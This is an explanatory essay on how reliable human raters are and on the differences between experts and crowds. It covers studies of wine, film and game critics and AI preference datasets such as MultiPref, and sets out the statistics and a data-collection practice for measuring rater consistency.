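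Users may agree much less. If their scores correlate at only 0.2, the shared part is 20 and the rest is 80. Averaging ten users reduces the 80 to 8, so the reliability of their average is 20/28, or 0.71. Ten users are slightly more reliable than two experts, and eight users would match the two experts. On these numbers, a developer who cared only about reliability would hire users whenever an expert cost more than four times as much as a user.

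*TasteBench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting how people will rate foods, uses the ratings of 627 untrained consumers, who agreed very little. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance, was only 0.077. When comparing two foods, the typical consumer agreed with the average of the others 65% of the time. Yet the ranking based on the whole panel's average was stable, with a reliability of 0.825 when the researchers split the panel in half and compared the halves. Likewise, the average score of a popular wine on Vivino can be stable even if individual drinkers disagree about it.

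The formula treats everything specific to a rater as error, including steady tastes, so a reliable average can still hide a disagreement like the one between Ana and Cleo. It also doesn't detect biases that the raters share. If everyone tends to prefer longer answers, they will agree more often, which raises ρ and the calculated reliability. Adding more raters with the same bias makes the average more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

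Bodington's review shows that wine judges share many biases. In an experiment by Ashton, judges rated New Jersey wines higher when they believed the wines were Californian, and rated Californian wines lower when they believed the wines came from New Jersey. Hiding the label prevents this, but other biases remain in blind tasting. For example, red wines tend to score higher than white ones, and tasters may favour wines that come first or last in a sequence. One study found this order effect to be stronger among people who knew more about wine.

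Developers can turn some shared biases into random error, which averaging does reduce. If raters tend to favour the answer on the left, developers can show each answer on the left to half of the raters, and the bias will cancel out over many verdicts. A preference for long answers has no equally simple fix, because length is part of the answer itself.

### Correcting a comparison for noise

Unreliable ratings also make groups look more different than they are. Suppose experts and users have scored the same answers, and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.40. It would be easy to conclude that the groups want quite different things. But random error in either set pulls the correlation towards zero, whatever the groups think. Spearman's correction for attenuation estimates what the correlation would be without that error:

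Corrected correlation = observed correlation/√(reliability of the first set × reliability of the second set)

If the experts' scores have a reliability of 0.5 and the users' scores 0.9, the square root of the product is about 0.67, and dividing the observed correlation of 0.40 by this gives about 0.60. Even if the two groups had exactly the same underlying view, scores this noisy would correlate at only about 0.67, so the 0.40 should be compared with 0.67 rather than 1.

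The reliabilities in the formula have to be those of the scores being compared. If these scores are averages over several raters, Spearman–Brown gives the reliability of the average. The experts' scores may well be less reliable than the users', even though experts are individually better judges, because a developer can afford only one or two experts per answer but perhaps dozens of users.

The correction is accurate only if the reliability estimates are. If the experts' true reliability were 0.2 instead of 0.5, the corrected correlation would be 0.94, and the two groups would appear to agree almost completely. A developer who estimates reliability from a few dozen repeats could easily be wrong by this much. Corrected correlations sometimes exceed 1, which is impossible for a true correlation. Reporting a range is safer than reporting a single figure.

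Developers can also choose which kind of reliability to use. Dividing by how well raters repeat their own scores removes only random error, so each rater's steady taste still counts as part of their view. Dividing by how well raters in the same group agree with each other also treats individual tastes as error, so it compares only the views experts share with the views users share. The second is usually the right choice for a developer who wants to know whether experts as a group differ from users as a group. Neither removes a bias common to both groups, and such a bias makes the groups look more alike than they should.

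### Psychiatrists, patents and a greeting

Researchers have begun to apply similar tests to people who rate AI answers. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 answers from four language models. The answers responded to invented messages, written as if from people with problems such as depression, psychosis and addiction. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes going through the scoring guide together and comparing practice ratings. Each then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including correctness, empathy and how clearly it stated the limits of what an AI can do.

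The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight qualities, below the common minimum of 0.40 for "fair" agreement. For all the ratings together, it was 0.269. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raises this to 0.52, and reaching 0.80 would take 11 psychiatrists.

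Hiring 11 psychiatrists wouldn't have resolved the disagreement among these three. They disagreed most about the limits of AI, where one psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a score of 2. In an interview, this psychiatrist explained that they gave a high score only if the answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested getting professional help. Of the 170 answers that the more lenient psychiatrist scored 4, the stricter one scored 163 as 2. Averaging those two scores gives a 3, which matches neither psychiatrist's standard.

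The interviews suggested that each psychiatrist had a coherent clinical philosophy. One asked first whether an answer could hurt someone. The second cared most about whether it would lead the person to seek help, since people may close the chat if an answer is safe but cold. The third looked for awareness of the user's culture and circumstances. Disagreement was also greater where mistakes could be most serious. Scores typically differed from the average by 0.60 of a point for answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 for answers about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

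Jafari and colleagues seem to overstate the dispute over the limits of AI when they call it an irreducible conflict of values. If the scoring guide had said whether an explicit reminder was required, the two psychiatrists would probably have given much closer scores, although they might still have disagreed about whether to require one. Each psychiatrist rated each answer only once, so nobody can tell how much of the remaining disagreement was random error. The 332 scores of 2 clearly weren't random, but the scores on other qualities may have been much noisier.

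People's explanations of their own scores aren't entirely trustworthy either. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) studied nine experts who had scored business proposals based on patents. The researchers asked the experts to write down their criteria and used these to adjust a language model to predict each expert's scores. For seven of the nine, the predictions were worse than when the model had only a description of the expert's background. This could be a failing of the method, which was tried on just one fairly small model. But the researchers also point out that the experts wrote their criteria after scoring the proposals and may have been rationalising. The same could be true of the people Jafari interviewed, since those interviews also came after the scoring.

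Lin and colleagues also had experts score some of the proposals again about three months later. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved up or down by one point. A one-point move can turn a preference between two proposals into a tie, or reverse it if both scores move. However, the reported percentages are all multiples of one eighth, so the sample may have been very small. Experts may also have had a real change of mind over three months, which is much less likely between two glasses of wine in the same flight.

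Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for existing repeats in public datasets. In PRISM, one person had scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. These scores probably don't reflect three different opinions of the reply. In about 20% of the 683 near-identical pairs that the same person had scored, the two scores differed by 15 points or more.

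They also examined PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI would be. When two requests meant the same thing but were worded differently, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

These errors didn't cancel out. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher, on average, than the less consistent half. When the researchers removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6% of requests. A developer who removed such raters for routine quality control would also adopt a stricter safety policy, perhaps without realising it.

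Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this kind of filtering would improve a reward model. The scale could also explain part of the link between consistency and strictness. A rater who scores almost everything above 90 has no room for a 15-point difference, so they will look consistent however little attention they pay.

The researchers also tried to predict inconsistency from people's demographics, politics and psychological traits, but these explained little or none of it. Developers therefore can't screen for it with a questionnaire and have to test for it directly. Repeating questions won't show whether raters have understood them differently, so the psychiatrist with the 332 scores of 2 might well have passed such a test perfectly.

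### Getting experts to agree

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tried to raise agreement as well as measure it. They needed human verdicts for a benchmark of how well AI models can judge research proposals in AI safety. Ten researchers in the field scored 135 proposals written by an AI model, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of two others from a separate discussion, so that two researchers who had persuaded each other wouldn't count as evidence of agreement.

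Before the discussions, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Afterwards, they agreed on 49% of all judgments, so the discussions didn't improve agreement overall. For judgments that the researchers had marked as strongly confident, agreement rose from 59% to 68%. The discussions seem to have helped mainly when people ended up sure of their view, though there were only 65 such comparisons.

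For the finished benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only strongly confident judgments in which the two proposals' scores, out of five, differed by at least two points. They also limited how often any one proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. They estimated human agreement on these pairs at 77%. A more conventional estimate was 83%, but it used only the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals. Both figures describe pairs selected for being clear, so the 53% is a better measure of how often AI safety researchers agree about proposals in general.

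Readers can also easily mistake an agreement rate for an accuracy rate. If two people are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree 68% of the time: both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time. Even a perfect judge would match either person's verdicts only 80% of the time. An AI model scored against human labels could therefore lose marks for being right when the label is wrong.

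The recorded discussions give some idea of why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases, one of them had misread the proposal. In 23%, they had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations. In another 21%, they weighted importance, novelty and feasibility differently, which a second reading of the proposal wouldn't resolve as it could a misreading.

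### Planting repeats in a preference dataset

A developer can run these checks as part of normal data collection. If 50 experts and 50 users each make 200 comparisons, 20 of each person's comparisons could be repeats of earlier ones, which would use 10% of the rating budget. Each repeat should come well after the original, with the positions of the two answers swapped. A rater who always clicks on the left will then contradict themselves every time, and one who clicks at random will do so about half the time.

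The repeats should include close calls between good answers as well as easy cases. Hodgson's judges were more consistent about wines they disliked, so a test made up mostly of bad answers would probably make the raters look more consistent than they are. The developer should also include some pairs in which the longer answer is plainly worse, to catch raters who always pick the longer one.

Measuring consensus requires several people from the same group to judge the same pairs. MultiPref has two expert verdicts per comparison, but they come from different people, so their disagreements alone can't show how reliable either expert is.

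Twenty repeats give only a fairly rough estimate of one rater's consistency. Someone who would give the same verdict 80% of the time in the long run will usually score between 60% and 95% on 20 repeats. The 1,000 repeats from the whole group give a much better estimate of the group's consistency, so developers should use repeats mainly to compare groups, and flag individuals only when they score very low.

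Reliability and consensus are most informative together. The invented figures below are for single scores, where the arithmetic is simplest:

| | Experts | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between a rater's first and second scores | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Correlation between two raters in the group | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Correlation between two raters, corrected for random error | 0.38 | 0.86 |

The two groups have different problems, though a developer who looked only at the middle row would think they had the same one. The users largely share a view but report it erratically, so collecting more ratings from them will produce a good average. Each expert rates consistently, but the experts disagree with one another. More ratings would give a stable average of their views, but the developer would do better to find out first what they disagree about, as Jafari and colleagues did by interviewing the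 psychiatrists.

The same reasoning applies to individuals. A rater who contradicts themselves on most of the repeats adds little but noise, and the developer can reasonably drop them after checking how many majority verdicts would change. A rater who passes the repeats but often disagrees with colleagues should stay, because they may have noticed something the others missed, like the men who tasted leather and iron in the wine. The developer can still remove such a rater if they turn out to be reliably wrong on factual questions with known answers.

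## How far critics and audiences differ in film, games and wine

Comparisons of critics and audiences give very different results depending on whether they look at individuals or group averages. In film, the average scores of the two groups have correlated at about 0.9, yet a single critic predicts what a given viewer will like no better than another viewer picked at random. Both findings can be right because averaging removes most of the disagreement within each group. Reports of a gap between experts and users therefore need to state whether they compare individuals or averages.

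### Individuals and averages in film

In *Taste versus the Market*, Holbrook and Addis (2007) compared the average reviewer score on Rotten Tomatoes with the average rating on the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), where any visitor can rate a film from 1 to 10. The two averages correlated at 0.92 for 219 films from 2000 and at 0.87 for 192 films from 2003. Each average combined many ratings; a film from 2000 typically had about 80 reviews and several thousand visitor ratings.

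Sloat reports in *Why Rotten Tomatoes Scores and Critics Reviews of Movies Clash* that Pascal Wallisch, a psychologist at New York University, and Jake Whritner surveyed 3,204 people about 209 films released between 1985 and 2004. People rated how much they had liked each film they had seen, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of 42 critics and rating sites. Wallisch writes in *Predicting Movie Taste*, published by The Creativity Post, that two viewers' ratings of the same films correlated at only 0.26 on average. The expected difference between their ratings was 1.25 stars on a scale from 0 to 4. Two critics' ratings correlated at 0.39.

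Age and gender had little effect on how much viewers agreed, according to *Our taste in movies is highly idiosyncratic* (2017), a university press release. Even Roger Ebert, probably the best-known American film critic of his time, predicted viewers' ratings no better than a random participant did.

Some of this disagreement must be random error, since many people were probably rating films they had seen years before. But error is unlikely to explain most of it. If viewers' ratings had a reliability of 0.7, for example, the correlation between two viewers, corrected for this error, would still be only 0.37.

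Wallisch also checked how well the averages on public sites predicted one person's ratings. IMDb's average had a correlation of 0.49 with a single viewer's ratings, compared with only 0.33 for the Rotten Tomatoes critics' average. Rotten Tomatoes predicted a single critic's ratings better, with a correlation of 0.55.

IMDb's 0.49 is close to the best that any average of viewers could do. If two viewers correlate at ρ, then one viewer and the average of k others correlate at:

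ρ√k/√(1 + (k - 1)ρ)

If the correlation between two viewers' ratings (ρ) is 0.26, the average of two viewers' ratings has a correlation of 0.33 with another viewer's, and the average of ten has a correlation of 0.45. Adding more viewers can't raise this above √0.26, or about 0.51. Two viewers picked at random should therefore predict a third about as well as all the critics on Rotten Tomatoes do.

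The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how large the gap between viewers and critics would look at each level. Most preference data consist of comparisons, so the last column converts each correlation, r, into the probability that viewers and critics would choose the same film from a random pair. Assuming that ratings follow a bell curve, this probability is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

| Viewers' side | Critics' side | Correlation | Same choice from a pair |
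|---|---|---|---|
| One viewer | One critic | 0.21 (calculated) | 57% |
| One viewer | Average of many critics | 0.33 (measured) | 61% |
| Average of many viewers | Average of many critics | 0.65 (calculated) | 72% |

The first correlation is 0.33 × √0.39 and the last is 0.33/√0.26. Individual opinions are the same in every row. The calculation treats everyone in a group as agreeing with the others about equally, which is only roughly true.

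The bottom row applies to a developer with many verdicts on every pair of answers. It shows how much the result would change if critics supplied the verdicts instead of viewers. The top row is closer to the situation where each item's label is based on one or two verdicts. In that case, replacing a viewer with a critic would change a lot of labels, but so would replacing the viewer with another viewer, since two viewers would make the same choice only about 58% of the time.

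The individual figures also show a limit on how well a single score can suit everyone. A correlation of 0.49 means that IMDb's average accounts for about a quarter of the variation in one viewer's ratings (0.49² = 0.24). A reward model that gives each answer one score has the same kind of limit, however good its data are.

A few viewers, whom the researchers called "superpredictors", predicted other people's ratings as accurately as the best averages of non-critics' ratings. Developers who want to know what most users like might do better to look for such people than to hire by credentials. Finding them is expensive, though, because many people must first rate the same items.

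Critics agree with each other more than viewers do, and training may be one reason. WSN's *Don't Judge a Film by its Rating* (2017) reports Wallisch's view that critics have a trained appreciation of film that is more nuanced than the average person's. Training could make critics notice more, or just teach them all the same preferences, and a correlation of 0.39 is compatible with either. Critics may also agree because they read one another's reviews.

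Holbrook and Addis's 0.92 is still well above the 0.65 in the table. This is probably partly because Wallisch picked films largely for their popularity, which may have left out much of the range in quality. A narrower range lowers correlations because fewer pairs of films differ obviously in quality. The two studies also used different questions. Wallisch asked people how much they liked a film, while IMDb's scale, as Holbrook and Addis describe it, runs from "awful" to "excellent".

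### Excellence, enjoyment and popularity

An earlier experiment by Holbrook and two colleagues suggests that this difference in wording matters. In the experiment, as described by Holbrook and Addis, trained musicians judged the excellence of 200 performances of "My Funny Valentine". One group of students without musical expertise also judged excellence, and a second group rated how enjoyable the performances were. The musicians' judgments correlated at 0.55 with the first group's judgments of excellence, but at only 0.37 with the second group's enjoyment ratings.

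Since both groups of students heard the same performances, much of the drop probably comes from the question they were asked, though some could be noise if people rate enjoyment less consistently than excellence. A researcher who asked the musicians about excellence and the students only about enjoyment would have found a larger gap between experts and ordinary listeners, and might have attributed all of it to taste.

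Critics' scores are even less closely related to a film's popularity. Holbrook and Addis measured popularity by the number of people who voted on a film on IMDb, regardless of the rating they gave. Its correlation with critics' scores was 0.25 for the 2000 films and 0.26 for the 2003 films. Many earlier studies had found similarly weak links between critics' opinions and commercial success, which could suggest that the public has poor taste.

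But a film's popularity also depends on how many cinemas show it and how heavily the studio advertises it. When Holbrook and Addis statistically removed the effects of opening screens, box-office takings and video rentals, the correlations rose to 0.56 and 0.55. The correction is debatable because people buy tickets for films they expect to like, so it also removes some of the public's preferences. Still, counting a film's viewers is clearly a worse way to learn what they think of it than asking them. Developers who count how often people use a chatbot feature have a similar problem, since usage depends partly on where the button is.

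Most reviews appear when a film opens, so some of the people who rate it later on IMDb will have read them. The close agreement between IMDb's ratings and critics' scores therefore doesn't show that the public reached its opinions independently. Holbrook and Addis acknowledge that they can't tell from their data whether reviews changed anyone's mind.

### From casual viewers to critics

Researchers don't always agree about who counts as an ordinary viewer. Jarrett (2009), in *Do professional movie critics evaluate films the same way as the rest of us?*, describes a study of 680 films by Jonathan Plucker and colleagues. They took professional critics' ratings from Metacritic and asked 169 undergraduates for theirs. They also used ratings from the film sites IMDb and Box Office Mojo to represent a group in between, which they called amateur critics. Holbrook and Addis had treated IMDb users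 as ordinary consumers.

Plucker and colleagues found that the opinions of professional critics, amateur critics and students overlapped but fell along a continuum, with professionals the harshest and students the most generous. Students who had watched more films gave lower ratings than other students, but were still more generous on average than either group of critics.

These results measure how strictly people rate films, so they don't show that people's taste moves towards that of critics as they see more films. A harsh student could still rank films quite differently from a harsh critic. Selection may also explain part of the pattern. Someone who sees three films a year can stick to ones they expect to love, while someone who sees a hundred will sit through more bad ones and give lower ratings on average.

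In Wallisch and Whritner's survey, pairs of people who had seen more of the same films tended to agree more in their rankings, up to about 100 to 120 shared films. Agreement then dipped before rising again at around 180, though few pairs can have had that many films in common. The messy pattern fits the idea that experience brings people's tastes closer together, but also the idea that people with similar tastes choose the same films.

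If expertise is a matter of degree, the size of the gap depends on where a researcher separates experts from non-experts. Comparing critics with IMDb users will probably give a smaller gap than comparing them with people who rarely go to the cinema. However, IMDb users' ratings broadly track the general public's. Holbrook and Addis cite an earlier study in which they correlated at 0.84 with those of a nationally representative sample of 1,970 people.

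Plucker's team suggested that different people need different "gatekeepers" to help them choose. One person might do best with a famous critic, another with an amateur online, and another with a neighbour. Wallisch similarly recommends finding a "movie twin", someone whose taste matches your own. These suggestions could help a developer who can offer users a choice, but not one who can train only one reward model.

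### Genres and changes over time

In *Are film critics losing sync with audiences?*, Follows compared Metascores with IMDb ratings for 10,449 films released in US cinemas from 2000 to 2019. Critics and audiences ranked genres similarly, with documentaries, historical films and biographies at the top and horror and thrillers near the bottom. But critics favoured documentaries, historical films and westerns more strongly than audiences did, while audiences were kinder to action, thrillers and science fiction. They agreed most about extremely good films and much less about bad ones.

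Follows also found that the correlation between critics and audiences fell fairly steadily over the two decades. This could have happened without anyone's taste changing, because the mix of films changed. Three of the four genres that most divided the two groups made up a growing share of releases, and cinemas showed more low-budget films, about which the groups disagreed more. Disagreement about low-budget films also grew, for reasons Follows could not identify.

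Noise in the critics' averages probably accounts for little of the gap between critics and audiences. Follows included only films with at least 10 professional reviews. If critics correlate with each other at 0.39, as in Wallisch's survey, the average of 10 critics' scores has a reliability of 0.86. Critics may agree less about obscure films, though, in which case noise would matter more.

Day and Kim (2023), in *Investigating polarisation in critic and audience review scores via analysis of extremes*, suggest more stability. They compared Rotten Tomatoes, Metacritic and IMDb scores for 225 films released from 2002 to 2016, and found that critics' scores on different sites correlated more strongly with each other than with audience scores. This held across five three-year periods. It doesn't contradict Follows, since the distance between critics and audiences could have grown while critics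 stayed closer to each other throughout. A gradual change would also have been hard to detect with an average of only 45 films per period.

The overall gap between critics and audiences therefore depends partly on which items they rated. A developer who measures the gap between experts and users on one mix of prompts should expect a different result on another, and should report the gap separately for each type of prompt, such as coding questions, medical questions and requests for poems.

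### Games

*What's in a Review* (Teixeira dos Santos, Lemmerich and colleagues, 2019) analysed more than a million game reviews on Metacritic, written by professional reviewers and players. The players' ratings were more polarised than the professionals', so a middling player average can hide strong disagreement, as it did for Ana and Cleo's wines.

*A NLP Approach to "Review Bombing" in Metacritic PC Videogames User Ratings* (2024) identifies only 68 PC games, out of about 5,200, whose average critic score was at least 4 points out of 10 higher than their average player score. No game had a gap that large in players' favour. Organised campaigns of hostile reviews may be responsible for many of the 68 cases.

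The professionals wrote more complex and less readable reviews, while the players' were more emotional. Players also posted reviews surprisingly long after a game's release and favoured older games. Nostalgia may partly explain this preference, as may selection, since someone who buys a ten-year-old game has probably heard that it's good. Developers often fix and expand games after release, so a critic who reviewed a game at launch and a player who tried it two years later may have played noticeably different versions.

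Teixeira dos Santos and colleagues tested whether early reviews could predict a game's later reputation. In the short term, a model using early player reviews was very good at predicting whether other players would like a game. Given one game that players went on to like and one that they didn't, it would rank the two correctly about 91% of the time. In the long term, early reviews by professionals and by players predicted a game's reputation equally well.

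The short-term result favours players because the model had to predict the opinions of other players. The reason this advantage disappears later is less clear. Perhaps the first players to post are mostly keen fans, who resemble other early players more than they resemble later ones. If so, developers should be careful with feedback from the first users of a new chatbot feature, who may also be unusually enthusiastic.

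### Wine: one crowd and eight critics

In *Crowdsourcing the assessment of wine quality*, Kopsacheilis, Analytis and colleagues (2024) matched 39,035 ratings by users of the Vivino app with critics' scores for 371 red wines from Bordeaux. The wines came from 41 châteaux and the 2004 to 2016 vintages (harvest years). The critics were six individuals and two publications, *Decanter* and the *Wine Advocate*, and every wine had scores from at least three of the eight.

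The researchers treated Vivino's average rating as one more critic's score. Its average correlation with the critics' scores was 0.40. The critics' own averages, which include their correlations with Vivino, ranged from 0.46 for Tim Atkin to 0.63 for Jeff Leve. Including Vivino lowers these averages. The average correlation between two critics was 0.57.

Correlations varied widely between pairs. Vivino's correlation was 0.50 with the *Wine Advocate* but 0.16 with *Decanter*, and the correlation between Atkin and the *Wine Advocate* was 0.25. Six of the 28 pairs of critics agreed less than the *Wine Advocate* and Vivino did. Switching from one critic to another could therefore change a buyer's recommendations more than switching from a critic to Vivino.

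These figures compare individual critics with an average of amateurs, typically 73 ratings per wine. A single Vivino user would agree with a critic much less. If two users' ratings correlated at 0.2, for instance, one user's ratings would correlate with one critic's at only about 0.18. Averaging all eight critics, however, would raise their correlation with Vivino to about 0.50. This is far below the 0.92 that Holbrook and Addis found between averages in film, but the comparison is a little unfair, because most of the wines were from prestigious châteaux and probably differed less in quality than a year's worth of films.

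Kopsacheilis and colleagues also tested whether the ratings followed the weather, a check that didn't depend on either group's opinion. Earlier research had found that warm growing seasons improve Bordeaux and that rain in August harms it by encouraging rot. They compared each château's ratings between good and bad years.

Critics and Vivino users both rated wines higher after warmer growing seasons and lower after a wet August or a hot September. An extra degree Celsius from April to August was associated with an increase of 0.63 standard deviations in Vivino's ratings and 0.83 in the critics'. (A standard deviation is a typical distance from the average.) The weather and a steady trend over the years together accounted for about 40% of the variation within châteaux in Vivino's ratings and just over 60% in the critics'. The researchers suggest that Vivino's ratings followed the weather less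 closely because amateurs' tastes are more varied.

This is encouraging but not conclusive evidence that both groups respond to something real in the wine. Vivino users can see the vintage on the label, and many will have read that 2005 was superb and 2013 dreadful, while critics also hear about the weather. The 371 wines also came from only 13 growing seasons, which is very few for estimating the effects of several weather variables at once.

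### Tonight's dinner or the cellar

The critics in this study tasted the wines from the barrel about 6 to 8 months after the harvest, at events where merchants decide what to buy. Vivino users drank them from the bottle, on average about seven years after the harvest. Young red Bordeaux is often harsh and improves with age. Kopsacheilis and colleagues argue that part of the gap arises because critics rate what they expect a wine to be like when it has matured, while amateurs rate how much they enjoy it now.

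After adjustment for the weather, Vivino users gave more recent vintages lower ratings, while critics gave them higher ones. In all 13 vintages, users tended to rate a wine more highly if it was older when they drank it. Once the researchers accounted for the wine's age at drinking, recent vintages no longer got lower ratings from users. So users seem to have marked young wines down for being young.

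For critics, the researchers relied on a 2017 analysis by the Global Wine Score team, which tracked how critics' scores changed when they retasted the wines in later years. If the critics had first judged only how the wines tasted at the time, their scores should have risen as the wines improved. On average, the scores stayed the same or fell very slightly, which suggests that the critics had already allowed for ageing.

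The explanation is plausible, but amateurs' ratings may have risen with the wine's age for other reasons. Within a single vintage, bottles drunk at a greater age were also reviewed more recently. If Vivino users had become more generous over the years, that alone would have produced the same rise with age in every vintage. People who keep a bottle for 12 years may also know more about wine, or be more determined to enjoy it, than those who open it after three.

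Kopsacheilis and colleagues sensibly advise people to follow the critics when buying wine to keep and the app when buying a bottle for dinner that evening. Neither buyer has to decide whose taste is better. An AI developer can likewise choose raters according to whether users want an answer that is pleasant to read now or one that will still be useful in a month.

### Medals compared with the app

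Competition judges agree with Vivino much less than these critics do. In a 2025 conference paper, *Crowdsourced the assessment of wine rating*, Cunev combined medals from more than 1,000 competitions into a score out of 100 for each wine, giving prestigious competitions more weight. For about 85,000 wines with both a medal score and a Vivino rating, the correlation ranged from 0.38 in South Africa to 0.03 in Georgia. It was 0.18 in France and 0.14 in the United States. In Bordeaux it was 0.16, while the average correlation between Vivino and the critics was 0.40.

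Cunev attributes the mismatch to different ways of judging. Competition judges taste blind under controlled conditions, while the brand, the label and the occasion can influence someone drinking at home. Among American red wines, 311 scored over 90 on Vivino but under 80 in competitions, and 183 scored over 90 on both. Among South African red wines, by contrast, 21 had that split and 163 scored over 90 on both.

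Two other things would lower the correlation even if judges and drinkers had identical tastes. The data include only wines that won a medal, so the worst wines are missing. Competition results are also very noisy, as Hodgson's work on inconsistent judges showed. If the medal scores had a reliability of 0.3 and Vivino's ratings 0.9, the corrected correlation for Bordeaux would be about 0.31, roughly twice the observed figure. Such low correlations don't support Cunev's conclusion that crowdsourced ratings are a reliable source of information, but they don't refute it either, because much of the noise may be in the medals.

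### Overlap, and who is right

In film and wine, the average opinions of experts and amateurs overlap substantially, and the gap between the groups is often smaller than the differences within them. Two viewers chosen at random disagree a great deal about films, and some pairs of wine critics agree less than a critic and the Vivino crowd do. A developer can therefore predict only a little about a particular rater's opinions from whether that rater was hired as an "expert" or a "user".

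Part of the remaining gap comes from people answering different questions, like the students who rated enjoyment instead of excellence, or the critics who judged what a wine would be like in ten years. None of these studies shows exactly how large that part is. To measure it, researchers would need experts and amateurs to rate both excellence and their own enjoyment for the same items, at the same time and without seeing labels or reviews. The "My Funny Valentine" experiment came close, but it didn't include a question about what the musicians enjoyed.

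The correlations also can't show which group is right. The correlation of 0.40 between critics and Vivino users measures only how closely their ratings move together, and either group, or neither, could be mistaken. Tests of prediction don't settle this either, because each group's ratings tend to be best at predicting that group's own tastes. IMDb's average is the better predictor of what a viewer will like, while Rotten Tomatoes is better for critics.

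The weather comes closest to an independent check, and the critics' ratings followed it more closely than Vivino users' ratings did. But a warm summer is only one cause of a good wine, and critics who knew about the summer could have scored accordingly. Even if they tasted its effects more accurately than users did, that would make them better judges of how the grapes had ripened but not of what other people would enjoy.

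## How far experts and crowdworkers differ when they judge AI answers

Experts and crowdworkers often pick different winners when they compare the same two AI answers, but they can still rank a handful of AI models in the same order. The most direct evidence comes from MultiPref, the dataset in which two crowdworkers and two experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons. Jha reanalysed the data and found that the groups picked opposite winners on 9.2% of the comparisons where both had a clear verdict, yet ranked six models identically. As with films, the gap between the groups looks very different in single verdicts than in averages.

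### Two experts and two crowdworkers

MultiPref's raters could prefer either answer or call a tie. The two experts on a comparison gave different verdicts 50.1% of the time, which is only a little better than chance. According to *ResponseRank*, about 26% of the verdicts are ties, and Jha reports that the rest favour answer B by 1.78 to 1. Two people answering at random in those proportions would disagree about 64% of the time.

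When two experts split, there is no majority, so any comparison between the groups depends on how the researcher treats splits. If every split counts as a tie, experts and crowdworkers name opposite winners on only 2.5% of comparisons. If a split counts as A whenever either rater chose A, and as B when one rater chose B and the other called a tie, the figure is 29.8%. Jha's main analysis avoids the problem by using only the 2,885 comparisons on which the raters within each group agreed. The groups' verdicts differed on 23.6% of these. They named opposite winners on 9.2%, or about 265 comparisons, and in the remaining disagreements one group called a tie.

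Jha describes 9.2% as a floor. Raters are more likely to agree when one answer is plainly better, so the unanimous comparisons are probably easier than average. Reversals should be more common among the other comparisons.

At least this many labels would change if a developer hired the other pair of raters. The figure doesn't show how often experts in general disagree with crowdworkers, because two pairs from the same group would also sometimes reverse each other's verdicts. Suppose experts and crowdworkers were a single population, and on every comparison 66% of people would pick one answer, 20% would call a tie and 14% would pick the other. Two people would then disagree about half the time, as MultiPref's experts do. Where two pairs were each unanimous, their verdicts would differ 22% of the time, and they would name opposite winners 7% of the time. These figures are close to Jha's, even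 though the example assumes no difference between the groups.

Real comparisons vary in difficulty, which would lower the figures in this example, so some of the 9.2% probably comes from differences between experts and crowdworkers. The comparisons where two of the four raters chose A and two chose B could show how much. If expertise made no difference, the two experts would agree in a third of them, and a much larger share would be evidence of a real gap. Jha doesn't report that share.

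Jha also looked at MT-Bench, another public set of comparisons, and found that verdicts differed on 30.5% of 246 unanimous cases and reversed on 8.5%. But the two groups were the benchmark's creators and experts they had recruited, so the result doesn't concern ordinary users. Verdicts reversed about as often between these two groups of specialists as between MultiPref's experts and crowdworkers, which is another reason not to attribute the whole 9.2% to expertise.

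### Why the ranking of models stayed the same

Each of the six models in MultiPref takes part in roughly 3,500 comparisons, and its win rate is its average result across them. If experts overturn about as many crowdworker judgments in a model's favour as against it, its win rate hardly changes. Switching from experts to crowdworkers changed the win rates by between -2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. The gaps between neighbouring models were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points, and the order of the models did not change.

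The shifts are also better evidence than the reversals that the groups really differ. If the models appear about equally often, random error alone would produce shifts of around 1 point. The observed shift of 1.9 points suggests that experts and crowdworkers favour slightly different models.

A longer leaderboard would probably be less stable. Two neighbouring models swap places if the difference between their shifts is larger than the gap between them, and Jha estimates that this difference has a standard deviation of 2.6 points. Six models spaced evenly over the observed range would be 4.0 points apart, so each of the five neighbouring pairs would have about a 6% chance of swapping, and the chance of at least one swap would be 28%. Ten models in the same range would be 2.2 points apart, which would raise the chance to about 20% for each pair and 86% for at least one swap. With 20 models,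 a swap would be almost certain.

The 28% is arguably too low even for the actual leaderboard, because the two models 0.8 points apart alone had a 38% chance of swapping. Applying the same method to the real, uneven gaps gives about 60%. Jha also got 28% by repeatedly resampling the comparisons, and takes the match as support for the method. The match may be a coincidence, since resampling keeps the shifts that occurred and varies only which comparisons count. Models on large public leaderboards are usually closer together than even spacing assumes, so their rankings should be more vulnerable than these calculations suggest.

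Developers train reward models on individual labels, not on a leaderboard. Jha expects the reversals to carry over to reward models but didn't test this, and they may carry over only partly. A reward model learns from thousands of comparisons, so reversals that follow no pattern should largely cancel out, as they did in the ranking. Consistent differences would not cancel out, so if experts usually marked down padded answers and crowdworkers didn't, for example, the two groups' reward models would learn different things about padding.

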